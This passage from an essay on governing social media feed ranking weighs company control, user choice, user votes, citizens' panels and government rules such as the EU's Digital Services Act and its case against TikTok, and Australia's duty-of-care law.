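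Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, starts from that kind of dispute in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He argues that the designers of AI systems shouldn't try to find the one true morality and build it in, because they would be imposing it on people who don't accept it. They should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair. He discusses three ways to find them, which would help the designers of a feed to different degrees:

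- They could look for values that people already share for different reasons, such as human rights. This would probably support flood warnings and rule out incitement to violence, but it wouldn't settle how much council news to show.
- They could ask what people would choose if they didn't know who they were going to be. As with feeds X and Y, the answer depends on how cautious the choosers are.
- They could combine people's actual views through voting or discussion. This can produce a definite answer, but somebody first has to decide who takes part and what the options are.

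In his essay, Lazar recommends goods that are useful to people whatever else they want from life, such as reliable information and the ability to act together. He concedes that people will still disagree about which posts provide these goods, and thinks democratic authorisation has to make up for the lack of agreement.

These arguments suggest four tests for a decision about ranking. The people it affects should have a say, and any rule it sets should apply to everyone alike. Its results should be good by a standard the decision-maker published beforehand. The people it disadvantages should get reasons they could accept without sharing the decision-maker's politics or financial interests. Outsiders should be able to audit the decision, challenge it and get it reversed.

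The last test is harder to meet for ranking than for content moderation. Users can appeal when a post is removed, but they will probably never know if a change in ranking weights means their posts reach 5% fewer people. Where harm comes from a pattern of posts rather than a single one, Lazar suggests letting outsiders observe what the platform does instead of giving each user a hearing. Reversing a change may also not fully undo its effects, because people can keep following accounts that the algorithm introduced them to, as they did in the 2023 experiment on X.

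### Leaving it to companies

Companies know more about ranking than anyone else. Their staff can watch spammers adapt, run experiments on millions of people and quickly fix a formula that works badly. An outside body would be slower and depend on the companies for most of its information. Companies can also claim an editorial role like that of a newspaper editor, who is not elected. Most people would object if a government or a referendum chose a newspaper's front page. Several platforms with different rules may also offer more variety than one public standard.

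Lazar accepts part of this case. He regards states as the biggest threat to fair public communication and private platforms as a possible protection against them. He thinks a company that sincerely tries to serve people's interests can have a provisional right to govern its platform, based on its competence and the lack of better institutions.

Users have also agreed to the company's terms, but Lazar gives two reasons why this does little to justify the company's right to decide. First, a user who leaves a platform loses touch with the people still on it, so many stay whatever they think of the rules. A reader who dislikes one newspaper, by contrast, can buy another and get most of the same news. Second, users' consent can't cover harm to people who never joined.

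Commercial aims cause further trouble. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) use the term for the control a platform has when it steers what users choose and businesses depend on it to reach those users. A local newspaper that gets most of its readers through Facebook is one such business. Franck and Peitz use independent advice to the user as their benchmark and list fifteen other objectives that may pull a ranking away from it.

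| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Value now | Earning from other firms' sales; selling the platform's own products; extracting more from users; paid placement; making room for adverts; learning users' preferences |
| Value later | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand to suit operations; making users depend on the company's other services; remaining the gateway to users |
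| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion on behalf of others; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; safety and integrity |

The public interest is on this list, so Franck and Peitz treat it as a possible departure from independent advice, as they do paid placement. That makes sense, because an adviser who thought only of the user might leave out a warning that mainly benefits the user's neighbours. But a company can then defend almost any departure as being in the public interest. The same change to a ranking can serve several objectives. If a platform shows more video, for example, it may lengthen visits, create space for adverts and learn more about each user's tastes. Franck and Peitz note that outsiders may see how a platform is designed without being able to infer the purpose. Users often can't tell whether a post is prominent because it is relevant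 or because someone paid.

Companies therefore do badly at giving public reasons for their decisions. When Facebook's staff chose a weight for the "angry" reaction, they asked which weight would be easier to defend, which is not the same as asking which was right. One person can also change a ranking for everyone. Lazar mentions that Twitter apparently boosted its chief executive's posts after he complained about getting too little attention.

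A company can improve its procedures without giving up control. Lazar finds the Oversight Board's decisions often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but argues that it has no right to govern because it exists by Facebook's unilateral decision. Meta also sets the Board's remit and controls how its judgments are carried out. The editorial argument is enough to justify letting companies have a character and a house style, but it is a much weaker reason to let them decide alone how much harm to non-users is acceptable.

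### Letting each user choose

Users could avoid much of this by choosing their own rankings. They know their own tastes, and no one has to justify to them a feed they have chosen. If a user wants cookery and no politics, it is hard to see why anyone else should have a say.

Few people use the controls they already have, as platform staff said in 2020. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1% and 10% of Twitter's users had opted out of its algorithmic feed. Better design can help. One platform at their 2024 workshop had increased use of its controls as much as tenfold by making them easier to find and prompting people to use them.

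A Meta document from 2021 suggests that low use of controls doesn't mean people are content with the defaults. When Meta showed the number of likes on posts by default and let users hide it, 0.72% did so. When Meta hid the number by default and let users bring it back, 35% left it hidden. If the two groups were otherwise similar, about a third of users would keep whichever setting Meta chose. Whoever chooses the default therefore decides for many people, even when a platform offers plenty of controls.

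Since October, Facebook has let users give instructions in plain language, which may reduce the effort of adjusting their feeds. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that the instructions cover the main feed and Reels, its short-video feed, and that Facebook may also ask a follow-up question when someone marks a post "Not interested". Some participants in the 2024 workshop had hoped for such a tool because people's wishes are too varied for a fixed menu. Others doubted that people who don't use buttons would write instructions.

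A user's instruction may also wear off. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Meta gives a newly added interest extra weight for only a limited period. Trattner argues that if someone pauses a topic for a month, reading one related article shouldn't end the pause. He also wants users to be able to suspend one interest without resetting the rest, and platforms to explain what they will show instead. These requirements are sensible, and without them the company still decides how long a user's choice lasts. But as Trattner points out, they don't help people who never open the settings.

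Users would have less to do if outside providers ranked their feeds. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama and several colleagues proposed in 2020 that independent companies should filter and rank what the large platforms carry. A user would choose a provider once, perhaps a newspaper, a church or a trade union, and let it set the weights, much as Bluesky's users already can. Daphne Keller, a specialist in internet law, supports the general idea but has asked how providers would make money and how they could rank friends' posts without seeing the friends' private data. Competition between providers would still let dissatisfied users switch to a different ranking without losing touch with the people they follow, which they can't do on most platforms.

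Neither controls nor providers can settle effects on others. Suppose 1,000 people each choose a feed full of rumours about a local family, and each choice adds an independent one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody attacks them. No single choice matters much, but the probability of at least one attack is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

The family has no setting to change. Lazar gives a similar example in which 1,000 people press buttons, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of drowning a man in a tank. He adds that punishing the individuals would be disproportionate, so the responsibility falls on the platform that combines their actions. A provider competing for the 1,000 customers has little reason to take that responsibility, since the family isn't paying for anyone's feed.

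Controls can also shift work to the wrong people. If a platform relies on blocking to deal with abuse, the targets have to protect themselves. Some users also turn controls against others, for example by reporting accounts to help their own cause. Individual choice is a good way to settle matters of taste, but when the decision is about what users may impose on others, the people affected must have a say.

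### Putting it to a vote

Voting gives people a say over shared effects, and Facebook tried it. In February 2009 the company changed its terms in a way that seemed to let it keep using people's content after they closed their accounts. It withdrew the change after protests, and Mark Zuckerberg promised users a part in setting the rules. A vote would bind the company only if at least 30% of active users took part. Under the terms users approved in the first vote, a later proposal would go to a vote if it drew 7,000 comments.

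| Vote | Ballots cast | Result | Approximate turnout | What Facebook did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2009, new terms or old | 665,654 | 74% for the new terms | 0.3% | Adopted the new terms |
| June 2012, changes to the terms and data policy | 342,632 | 87% against the changes | 0.04% | Made the changes |
| December 2012, ending the votes | 668,872 | 88% against ending them | 0.07% | Ended the votes |

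By the last vote Facebook had about a billion users, so the turnout threshold was around 300 million people, nearly the population of the United States. The company won by default if too few people voted. Facebook said it ended the system because using the number of comments to trigger votes had rewarded quantity over quality. This was probably true, since campaigners had urged people to post the same text.

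Removing the threshold would not have made the vote representative. The 589,141 people who voted to keep the system were about 0.06% of users, and because they had chosen to take part, they probably cared more about privacy and company rules than most users did. A random sample of 1,000 users would have been a better guide to what users in general thought, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. None of the three votes was about ranking, which is harder to explain on a ballot than a privacy policy.

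### What a majority can settle

Suppose, though, that everyone votes and the question is simple. A platform asks five users to set λ, the weight on public value in its ranking formula. Their ideal values are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 1.2 and 2, and each prefers values closer to their own ideal.

The middle voter's choice, 0.5, beats every alternative. The middle voter and the two with higher ideals form a majority that prefers it to any lower number, and the middle voter and the two with lower ideals form a majority that prefers it to any higher number. The same argument works for any odd number of voters. The Scottish economist Duncan Black set it out in the 1940s.

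Taking the median also discourages exaggeration. If the platform used the average, λ would be 0.82, and the person who wants 2 could push it to 2.42 by asking for 10. The median would still be 0.5. But the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Someone who lives beside the river and badly wants more warnings has the same influence as someone who mildly prefers fewer.

The median also depends on who votes. At λ = 0.5, the angry post stays at the top of the three-post feed, ahead of the flood warning. If two residents who don't use the platform also vote, with ideals of 1 and 1.5, the median rises to 1 and the flood warning moves to the top, even though nobody has changed their mind.

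A vote between three rival values may produce no winner. For example, three voters might have to choose whether a feed should put news, safety or enjoyment first.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | S | E |
| 2 | S | E | N |
| 3 | E | N | S |

Voters 1 and 3 prefer news to safety, voters 1 and 2 prefer safety to enjoyment, and voters 2 and 3 prefer enjoyment to news. Each option loses to another by two votes to one, so the majority's preferences form a cycle, even though each voter's own preferences are consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785.

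If the platform holds two rounds, the option that sits out the first round always wins. If news faces safety first, news wins that round and then loses to enjoyment. If safety faces enjoyment first, news wins overall, and if enjoyment faces news first, safety does. An official who knows the voters' preferences can therefore choose the result by choosing the order, even if every vote is counted correctly.

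A feed can mix values, but majority voting may still fail to settle on a compromise. Suppose a feed has 12 places to divide between news, safety and enjoyment, and each of the three voters now wants as many places as possible for their own first choice. An equal split of 4–4–4 loses to 6–6–0, because the news and safety voters both gain. That loses to 0–7–5, which loses to 5–0–7, which loses to 6–6–0 again. The equal split loses to all three, although most people would probably call it the fairest.

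If three voters each pick one of the six possible orders at random, such a circle appears about once in 18 times, and real people's views are not random. Some voting rules, such as giving points for first and second places, always produce a winner. But the economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Different rules that seem fair can choose different feeds, so someone has to decide which rule to use.

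Discussion may help people see a question in the same terms, for instance as a choice between more and less protection. The median then regains its advantages, even if people still disagree on the answer. Christian List and three colleagues studied opinion polls taken before and after people deliberated in groups, and reported in 2013 that people's rankings fitted better along a single line afterwards, especially on subjects they had thought little about before. Most people have thought very little about ranking weights, which is one reason to expect more from deliberation than from a ballot alone.

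### Panels chosen by lot

In *Towards Platform Democracy* (2021), Aviv Ovadya, who co-wrote the case for bridging, proposed a way to combine discussion with fair representation. A platform facing a disputed decision would convene an assembly of ordinary people, chosen by lot to reflect the population the decision affects, and pay them for their time. They would hear from and question experts and interested groups, discuss the matter with help from trained facilitators, and make recommendations. Ireland used a similar assembly before its 2018 referendum on abortion.

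Ovadya argues that citizens' panels would relieve chief executives of decisions that many of them don't want to make, and would be harder for political parties to bully. Because members are chosen at random, the loudest users can't appoint themselves. Members also have time to study a question, which hardly anyone does before casting one of millions of votes.

Meta has tried several versions of citizens' panels. In 2022 it hired the Behavioural Insights Team, a British consultancy, to bring together about 250 Facebook users from five countries. The consultancy asked them, in three groups, what Meta should do about misleading climate content that doesn't clearly break its rules. The groups met online, heard from outside experts and Meta staff, and voted on options that Meta had offered. Meta told the journalist Casey Newton that the groups had reached similar conclusions, but wouldn't tell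 him what those were.

That December, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a much larger Community Forum on bullying and harassment in closed virtual-reality spaces. More than 6,000 people from 32 countries took part in small online groups, and Stanford surveyed them before and after. Participants became more willing to let the platform record video there to deal with abuse, and 82% recommended that Meta use the format for future decisions. In another forum in 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how AI chatbots should behave.

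These forums showed that people in many countries will spend hours on a platform's problems and change their minds as a result. But the forums did little to change who decides, because Meta chose the subjects and wasn't bound by the answers. It has never let a forum set the weights in its feeds, although the climate question came close, since one obvious answer to it is to show some posts to fewer people. Lazar warns of "participation theater", in which a company advertises its democratic intentions while keeping control of the agenda and of what happens afterwards. The participants' views could have influenced Meta, so the forums weren't a sham, but outsiders had no good way to find out whether those views had any effect.

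Even a panel with real power would face objections about how well it represents the public. A group that makes up 1% of the population has no member on a randomly chosen panel of 100 about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). Organisers can reserve places, but then they have to decide which groups get them. Many people also decline the invitation, and those who accept may be unusually patient or interested.

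The political philosopher Cristina Lafont raises a deeper objection in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020). She argues that giving a small panel the final word requires everyone else to defer blindly to people who are no longer like them, because the panel has learned things and changed its mind. A user who dislikes the new feed can't vote the panel out. Her objection seems right for panels that disband after reporting, but it is weaker if the panel publishes its reasons, other people can challenge them, and a new panel reconsiders the decision after a year. The organisers could also give the same material to two panels that don't communicate. If one chose a λ of 0.3 and the other 1.5, nobody should treat either number as the considered view of the public.

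Citizens' panels are too slow to approve every change to the ranking weights. They are better suited to making the value judgements behind the weights, such as how many visits a platform should give up to keep residents better informed. Engineers can measure that trade-off, but this gives them no special right to decide whether it is worthwhile.

Dividing the decision therefore seems better than leaving it to companies, users or a panel alone. Users could choose the subjects and style of their own feeds. A panel that includes non-users could set a minimum for public values and a limit on harm to others. The company could decide how to meet both, and outside auditors could check the results. If the panel set a minimum λ of 0.5, for example, each user could choose a higher value but not a lower one. People would argue about where taste ends and harm to others begins, and a user who wants no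 local news would resent the minimum. That user would at least have had the same chance as everyone else of sitting on the panel, and would know when the next panel could change the minimum.

The company would also have to commit to following the panel's answer before knowing what it was, and keep that commitment even if it proved expensive. Facebook's promise to let users vote on its rules lasted less than four years, and the users who voted to keep it had no way to enforce it.

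## May governments set the criterion?

A government can enforce the kind of promise that Facebook dropped by writing it into law, demanding a company's internal documents and fining the company if it breaks the promise. Since 2022, governments have required, or proposed requiring, platforms to look for harms and reduce them, limit the signals their feeds use, give users a choice of feed, reserve good positions for certain broadcasters and, in China, promote values the government prescribes. A law that prescribes values gives the government much more control over ranking than one that requires a risk assessment, so it needs a stronger justification.

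### Assessing and reducing risks

The strictest parts of the EU's Digital Services Act apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces them. Article 34 requires these platforms to assess the "systemic risks" of their services at least once a year, and before launching anything likely to have a critical effect on those risks. It lists four kinds:

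- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, including free expression, media pluralism, privacy and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects related to gender-based violence, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being.

Platforms must consider how their ranking algorithms contribute to each risk. Article 35 then requires them to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find, which may include changing the algorithms. Independent auditors check the results every year.

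The company therefore writes the first account of its own harms. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the account TikTok wrote in 2025. TikTok acknowledged that recommendations based on past viewing can narrow what people see, and that repeated videos on some themes may harm their well-being even if every video complies with TikTok's rules. But it rated these risks only as part of a broad category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also covers long sessions, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rated the category medium-high before safeguards and medium after them.

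A combined rating can hide a serious failure. Suppose that long sessions reduce the well-being of 300 users by 1 point each, and that streams of distressing videos reduce the well-being of four users by 50 points each. The total harm is 500 points. A screen-time reminder that halves the first harm cuts the total to 350 but leaves the four people in most danger no better off.

TikTok's evidence for the lower rating is also weak. Its main safeguard, dispersion, spaces out similar videos that break no rule, but the evidence it cites is the removal of videos that do break its rules, on subjects such as self-harm. Isola points out that removals don't show whether a user still gets a fifth permitted video on the same theme. TikTok doesn't publish how much repetition it allows, either. If it allowed one video in five on a theme, someone who watched 300 videos a day would still see 60 on that theme.

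### The finding against TikTok

On 6 November 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's For You feed breaches both articles. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the algorithm recommends, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission alleges that these "rabbit holes" can damage the mental health of users, especially minors and vulnerable adults, and that TikTok neither assessed the danger adequately nor did enough about it.

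*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (Martin, 2026) reports that officials examined some 20,000 videos with advice from psychiatrists, psychologists and specialists in how ranking systems are built. They deliberately concentrated on videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules, such as "what I eat in a day" clips. One official called this the "least harmful" category of content. The alleged harm comes from seeing hundreds of similar videos in a row, which a rule about individual posts can't prevent.

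Officials also obtained internal documents and data from TikTok, but said they hadn't needed the exact algorithm. They are keeping their test methods secret so that platforms can't design their systems to pass them. This secrecy is a sensible precaution against Goodhart's law, but it makes the finding harder for others to check.

The Commission considers TikTok's existing safeguards ineffective because dispersion leaves too much repetition, refreshing the feed helps only briefly, and tapping "not interested" stops working after a while. Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes the Commission's explanation that the algorithm prioritizes viewing time over users' choice to see less of something. The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users say they want, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly.

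An invented formula shows how viewing time can override a user's request:

Score = 0.1 × predicted seconds of viewing − 5 × P(not interested)

| Video | Predicted seconds | P(not interested) | Score | Score without viewing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss | 40 | 0.15 | 4.00 − 0.75 = 3.25 | −0.75 |
| Pottery | 25 | 0.02 | 2.50 − 0.10 = 2.40 | −0.10 |

The weight-loss video ranks first because this user tends to watch such videos for longer, although she is far more likely to reject it than the pottery video. Removing viewing time from the ranking would put the pottery video first, and so would raising the weight on "not interested" from 5 to 12. The second change would still let viewing time help rank everything else. Keeping viewing time may matter to TikTok because few people use controls, and a feed that depended on them would have little information about most of its users.

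TikTok rejects the finding. The Express Tribune's *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026) quotes a company statement that calls the Commission's claims "fundamentally inaccurate" and says TikTok already gives users "direct and intuitive control". TikTok can now examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. If the Commission confirms the breach, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

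The demand for regular testing raises a further problem, because a platform can't learn whether a safeguard works without withholding it from some users. Martin describes an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, of the case of Chase Nasca, an American 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after viewing a stream of content about sadness and suicide. He was in a control group of about 10% of users who did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A group that size leaves millions of people unprotected, and a much smaller one would usually be enough to test the safeguard.

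### Limits on engagement signals

The investigation also inspired part of the KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026. According to Martin, the Act would stop platforms relying solely on engagement signals when they choose what to show children. A formula can meet that requirement and still rank posts in the same order as engagement alone. In the three-post example, giving public value a weight (λ) of 0.1 leaves the angry post first with 1.11, followed by the photo with 0.64 and the flood warning with 0.59. Requiring a minimum weight wouldn't help much, because its effect depends on the scale of the scores. Regulators would do better to limit something they can observe in the feed, such as the number of similar videos a child sees in an hour.

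Lawmakers also have to define what counts as an engagement signal. Platforms record when a user follows an account, lingers on a video or taps "not interested", but following and tapping are more deliberate than lingering.

Australia went further in its draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026*, published in September. The draft classed every personalised recommender as having "negative behavioural impacts" and required social media services to switch such features off for children under 16. This requirement is easier to check than a limit on signals, but it also removes recommendations that might benefit a child.

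### A choice of feed

A government can also leave the criterion to users and regulate how they choose. The DSA does this in Articles 27 and 38, which require platforms to explain their ranking and the largest ones to offer a feed without profiling. Neither article specifies how a platform should order that feed. A platform could show everyone the most popular posts first, which involves no profiling but may still favour the posts that start the most arguments.

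The two articles don't specify how long a user's choice should last, either. In October 2025, a court of first instance in Amsterdam ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed without profiling, and to remember that choice instead of returning them to the default. The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom had brought the case. Isola expects a further EU law, the Digital Fairness Act, to deal with controls for features such as autoplay and endless scrolling.

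Australia's parliament passed its Digital Duty of Care Act on 25 November 2026, and the duty takes effect in a year. Reports describe the Act's feed choice in different ways:

- Smalley (2026), in *Australia passes tough legislation requiring big tech to preempt foreseeable harms*, writes that users will be able to opt out of algorithmic feeds.
- Stan (2026), in *Australia passes online safety law letting users sue big tech*, describes a switch that platforms must offer and keep easy to find.
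- Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026) describes a notification that asks new and existing users to choose a default, either an algorithmic feed or one that contains only accounts they follow.

The third description matches the government's September announcement, *My feed, My Way*, by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese and Communications Minister Anika Wells. Secomb reports in *Anika Wells' social media algorithm laws questioned* that the government called the measure a "neutral choice" and avoided the terms "opt-in" and "opt-out". The Greens, whose votes the government needed in the Senate, had asked for a stronger rule requiring platforms to get a user's explicit consent before showing an algorithmic feed, according to Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*. None of these versions makes a chronological feed the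 default for everyone.

The September draft contained no notification. Section 26 let the minister require particular services to provide particular "user empowerment tools", such as control over the kind of content the services recommend. *Digital duty of care*, a commentary by the law firm Mallesons, headed its discussion "My feed, my way - or the Minister's way". The lower house later made 23 amendments, and the Greens obtained more. If the final Act keeps the draft's structure, the minister will set the details of users' choice in later rules, which could change without a new Act.

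Those details will probably determine how many people leave the algorithmic feed. Meta's test with like counts showed that very few people look for a setting, but many keep the default. A switch in a menu might therefore reach only about one user in a hundred. Requiring every user to answer a question would avoid this problem, though the company could still influence the result through the wording and the colour of the buttons.

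The draft's definition of a recommender also needs care because, read literally, it would cover the feed that the government offers as the alternative. The definition applies to any feature that selects material using information associated with a user's account, which includes the list of accounts the user follows.

A following-only feed won't contain the flood warning unless the user follows the council or somebody who shares its posts. In the 2020 experiments, chronological feeds also raised the share of views going to untrustworthy sources. A right to choose one's own feed doesn't protect the family from rumours about them in other people's feeds.

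### Places for public broadcasters

Prominence rules reserve good positions for certain publishers. The UK government proposed one in a 2026 green paper, according to *This proposal has YouTube worried about its recommendation algorithm* (Sood, 2026). YouTube and TikTok would have to make news from the BBC, ITV and the other public service broadcasters easier to find, particularly during major news events and emergencies. YouTube emailed creators to warn that it might have to promote broadcasters ahead of videos that viewers are more likely to watch. It also argued that its homepage would feel less personal. The consultation closed on 31 August, and the government was then to decide whether to proceed.

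YouTube's objection is much stronger against a permanent rule than an emergency one. Reserving one place in ten would take up 10% of a feed's places over a year if the rule always applied, but about 0.14% if it applied on only five days, when many people would be looking for news anyway.

The rule's main attraction is that nobody has to judge individual videos, because the broadcasters already have public duties. But this makes it imprecise: a BBC clip about a quarrel in Westminster could qualify while a council's flood warning didn't, since councils aren't broadcasters. Somebody also has to declare an emergency, and a government with that power could use it to influence coverage of its own crises. The benefits are uncertain too. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, added news slightly reduced hostility but didn't improve people's knowledge of current events.

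Germany has a more detailed rule, but for a different kind of service. Its Interstate Media Treaty, in force since November 2020, requires the menus of smart televisions and similar devices to make public broadcasters easy to find, along with private services that contribute especially to the diversity of opinion and programmes. Media authorities independent of the government decide which private services qualify. Their criteria include how much of a service's output is news or regional and local information, how much of its output it produces itself and how accessible it is to disabled people. These criteria come closer to a definition of public value than anything in the DSA.

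The prominence duty doesn't extend to social media feeds. For feeds, the treaty requires platforms to disclose their main ranking criteria and forbids them to systematically disadvantage journalistic services without good reason. A television menu is also easier to regulate than a feed, because an inspector can see where a broadcaster's app appears on the screen but would need a large sample of users to find out how often a feed shows the broadcaster's reports.

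### Values prescribed by the state

China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect on 1 March 2022. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, issued them with three other agencies. Article 6 requires providers to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy", the Communist Party's term for uplifting and politically acceptable content. Article 11 requires them to display material that fits these values in prominent places, such as home screens, trending lists and pop-up windows. Providers whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the regulator.

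Many of China's other rules resemble those in the EU and Australia. Providers must let users turn off personalised recommendations, a right Chinese users had more than four years before Australia's parliament passed its law. Providers must also let users choose or delete the tags that describe their interests, and may not design algorithms that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. The rules encourage providers to break up runs of similar content, much as TikTok's dispersion is supposed to do.

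A government therefore doesn't gain the right to make a rule just because the rule is sensible. Chinese users can't vote out the officials who decide which values are mainstream, get an independent court to overrule them, or campaign freely against those values. A defender of the system could reply that the party already knows what is good for the community, but that is a single-ideal theory of the public interest, which has the usual difficulty with people who dissent.

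### The case for the state

Elected governments have a better claim to set the criterion than China's government does. For effects beyond the platform, they also have a better claim than companies. Every voter has an equal say in choosing a parliament, whether or not they use TikTok. The family in the rumour example has no say in Facebook's decisions or other people's settings, but its members can vote, lobby their representative and go to court.

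Voters can also undo what a government has done. ABC News' *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk* (2026) reports that the Act passed the lower house by 97 votes to 43 and the Senate by 36 to 23. The opposition leader, Angus Taylor, promised to repeal it if his party wins the 2028 election. Even if his party loses, Australians will have had a chance to reject the law, which Facebook's users never get when the company changes a ranking weight.

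The mandate for any particular rule is weaker than those votes suggest. People elect a government for many reasons. Labor won its majority in May 2025, seven months before Teach Us Consent, which leads the campaign for opt-in feeds, published its open letter to Albanese. The European Parliament and national governments passed the DSA, but the commissioners who enforce it don't hold elected office.

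States also have power comparable to the platforms', but they can use it too slowly. Suppose a ranking change would cost a company 1% of its annual turnover, and an investigation takes three years. By waiting, the company saves 3% of a year's turnover. A 6% fine outweighs that saving only if the company thinks it is more likely than not to pay it, and a 2% fine never does. The Commission opened its proceedings against TikTok in February 2024, and nearly three years later the finding is still preliminary. According to Stan, Wells has noted that European courts tend to award only part of the maximum penalty.

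Two features of the laws make delay less attractive. The DSA lets the Commission add daily penalties if a company continues a breach after being ordered to stop. In Australia, individuals and groups will be able to sue platforms themselves. The Greens secured that right in their deal with the government, along with a rise in the maximum fine from A$109 million to 5% of global revenue.

### Censorship, capture and vague terms

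Taylor called the Australian bill "a blank check for political censorship". The US ambassador to Australia, David Brat, argued that vaguely defined harms, backed by such large fines, would push platforms to censor lawful speech. Albanese, quoted by Smalley, answered that Australians will now decide for themselves what they see instead of "someone in the United States deciding". This answers the objection to the feed choice, but not the objection to the duty to protect people from harmful material, because that duty leaves users no choice.

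The ambassador's argument has a plausible mechanism. If a law punishes a platform for showing harmful posts but not for hiding harmless ones, the platform has a reason to hide posts it is unsure about. Suppose a classifier gives each of 50 posts a 2% chance of counting as harmful. A cautious platform demotes all 50, which on average suppresses 49 lawful posts to catch one, and the people who wrote them are unlikely to notice.

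The TikTok case avoids part of this problem because the Commission objects to repetition, not to any opinion. But the Commission still has to decide which themes are dangerous when repeated. A run of sad videos may comfort one viewer and harm another, and the experiment that hid toxic posts appears to have made people lonelier. Before ordering a permanent change to the feed, the Commission should seek evidence that the change makes users better off, as well as evidence that they see fewer similar videos.

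Vague terms make these judgements harder to predict. The Australian draft's list of material harmful to children included anything that promotes "hostile attitudes towards women or gender equality", which might have covered a video opposing gender quotas. Parliament later tightened the definition, and Wells said it was aimed at material that pushes violence and harassment at children, not at opinions about feminism.

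The DSA's term "civic discourse" would be harder to define precisely, because people disagree about what healthy politics looks like. In the 2023 experiment on X, the algorithm showed fewer posts from news organisations and moved some users towards conservative positions. Officials could disagree about whether either result was a negative effect on civic discourse. Regulators already face this kind of question. In December 2024, the Commission opened an investigation into how TikTok had handled risks to Romania's presidential election, including those from its recommender system.

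Australia's draft largely avoided the issue. UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, criticises the draft because, although it covers harmful content and conduct, it probably does not cover risks to democracy, elections, media freedom or fundamental rights. The omission leaves serious risks without a regulator, but it also prevents ministers from deciding what good political debate is. Because there is so little agreement on that, the narrower duty seems safer for a government to enforce directly.

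The opposition also objects, in the Liberal Party of Australia's *Coalition opposes Labor’s digital duty of care bill it’s current form*, that the draft gave the communications minister too much power over lawful speech, news and political debate. The minister could add to the lists of harmful material and of design features with negative impacts. The draft required the minister to consult the online safety regulator before adding to them, and either house of parliament can normally strike down such additions. But it didn't require consultation before the minister specified the tools for controlling a feed.

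Governments may also use the rules to benefit themselves or the organisations that help to write them. International election observers found in 2022 that Hungary's public broadcaster favoured the governing party, so a rule that promoted its reports in every feed would have amplified that bias. Broadcasters gain from prominence, and regulators depend on platforms for much of their information. Fixed criteria and an independent body, as in Germany, reduce this danger. But an agency's formal independence gives little protection when the standard it applies is vague, as the dispute between the FCC and ABC shows.

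### The American limit

In the United States, the First Amendment rules out some of these laws and may rule out others. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from suppressing political views. Texas prohibited them from removing or demoting posts based on viewpoint, and Florida restricted how they could rank posts by or about political candidates.

The Supreme Court considered both laws in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) and sent the cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined the full range of services the laws might cover. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, also explained how free speech applies to products such as Facebook's main feed. She wrote that a company makes expressive choices, as a newspaper editor does, when it selects and orders other people's posts under its own content standards, and that a state can't override those choices merely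 to produce what it considers a better balance of speech.

A law that set a minimum λ for local information would probably fail for this reason. It would make companies favour some posts because of their content. A British-style prominence rule would also be vulnerable. In 1997 the court did uphold a law that made cable companies carry local television stations. But cable companies controlled which channels reached the home, and the law's stated aim was to preserve free broadcasting, not to improve the mix of views.

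Kagan left open how the rule applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour and has no content standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether an algorithm that just shows people what it predicts they will like expresses anything. If courts decide that it doesn't, a feed designed to promote public values will have stronger constitutional protection than one that only maximises engagement. A company that feared regulation could then strengthen its legal position by adding a quality score.

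Later rulings have left states some room:

- In August 2024 a federal appeals court allowed part of a lawsuit against TikTok over the death of a ten-year-old girl who had attempted a dangerous challenge from her feed. It reasoned that if recommendations are the platform's own speech, the law that shields platforms from liability for users' posts doesn't cover them. Another appeals court applied the shield to Facebook's algorithm in February 2025.
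- In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell it or see it banned. The court relied on the risk to Americans' data, and not on the government's fear that China would manipulate the feed.
- In September 2025 a third appeals court refused to block most of a Californian law that bars platforms from showing personalised feeds to minors without a parent's consent. It held that whether an algorithm is expressive depends on the facts about that algorithm. It did block a rule that hid like counts from minors by default.

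Rules about data, children and choice are therefore more likely to survive in American courts than rules about which opinions or subjects deserve attention. The old broadcasting standard does not justify the second kind of rule online, because it rested on the scarcity of frequencies.

### Which laws define a public interest?

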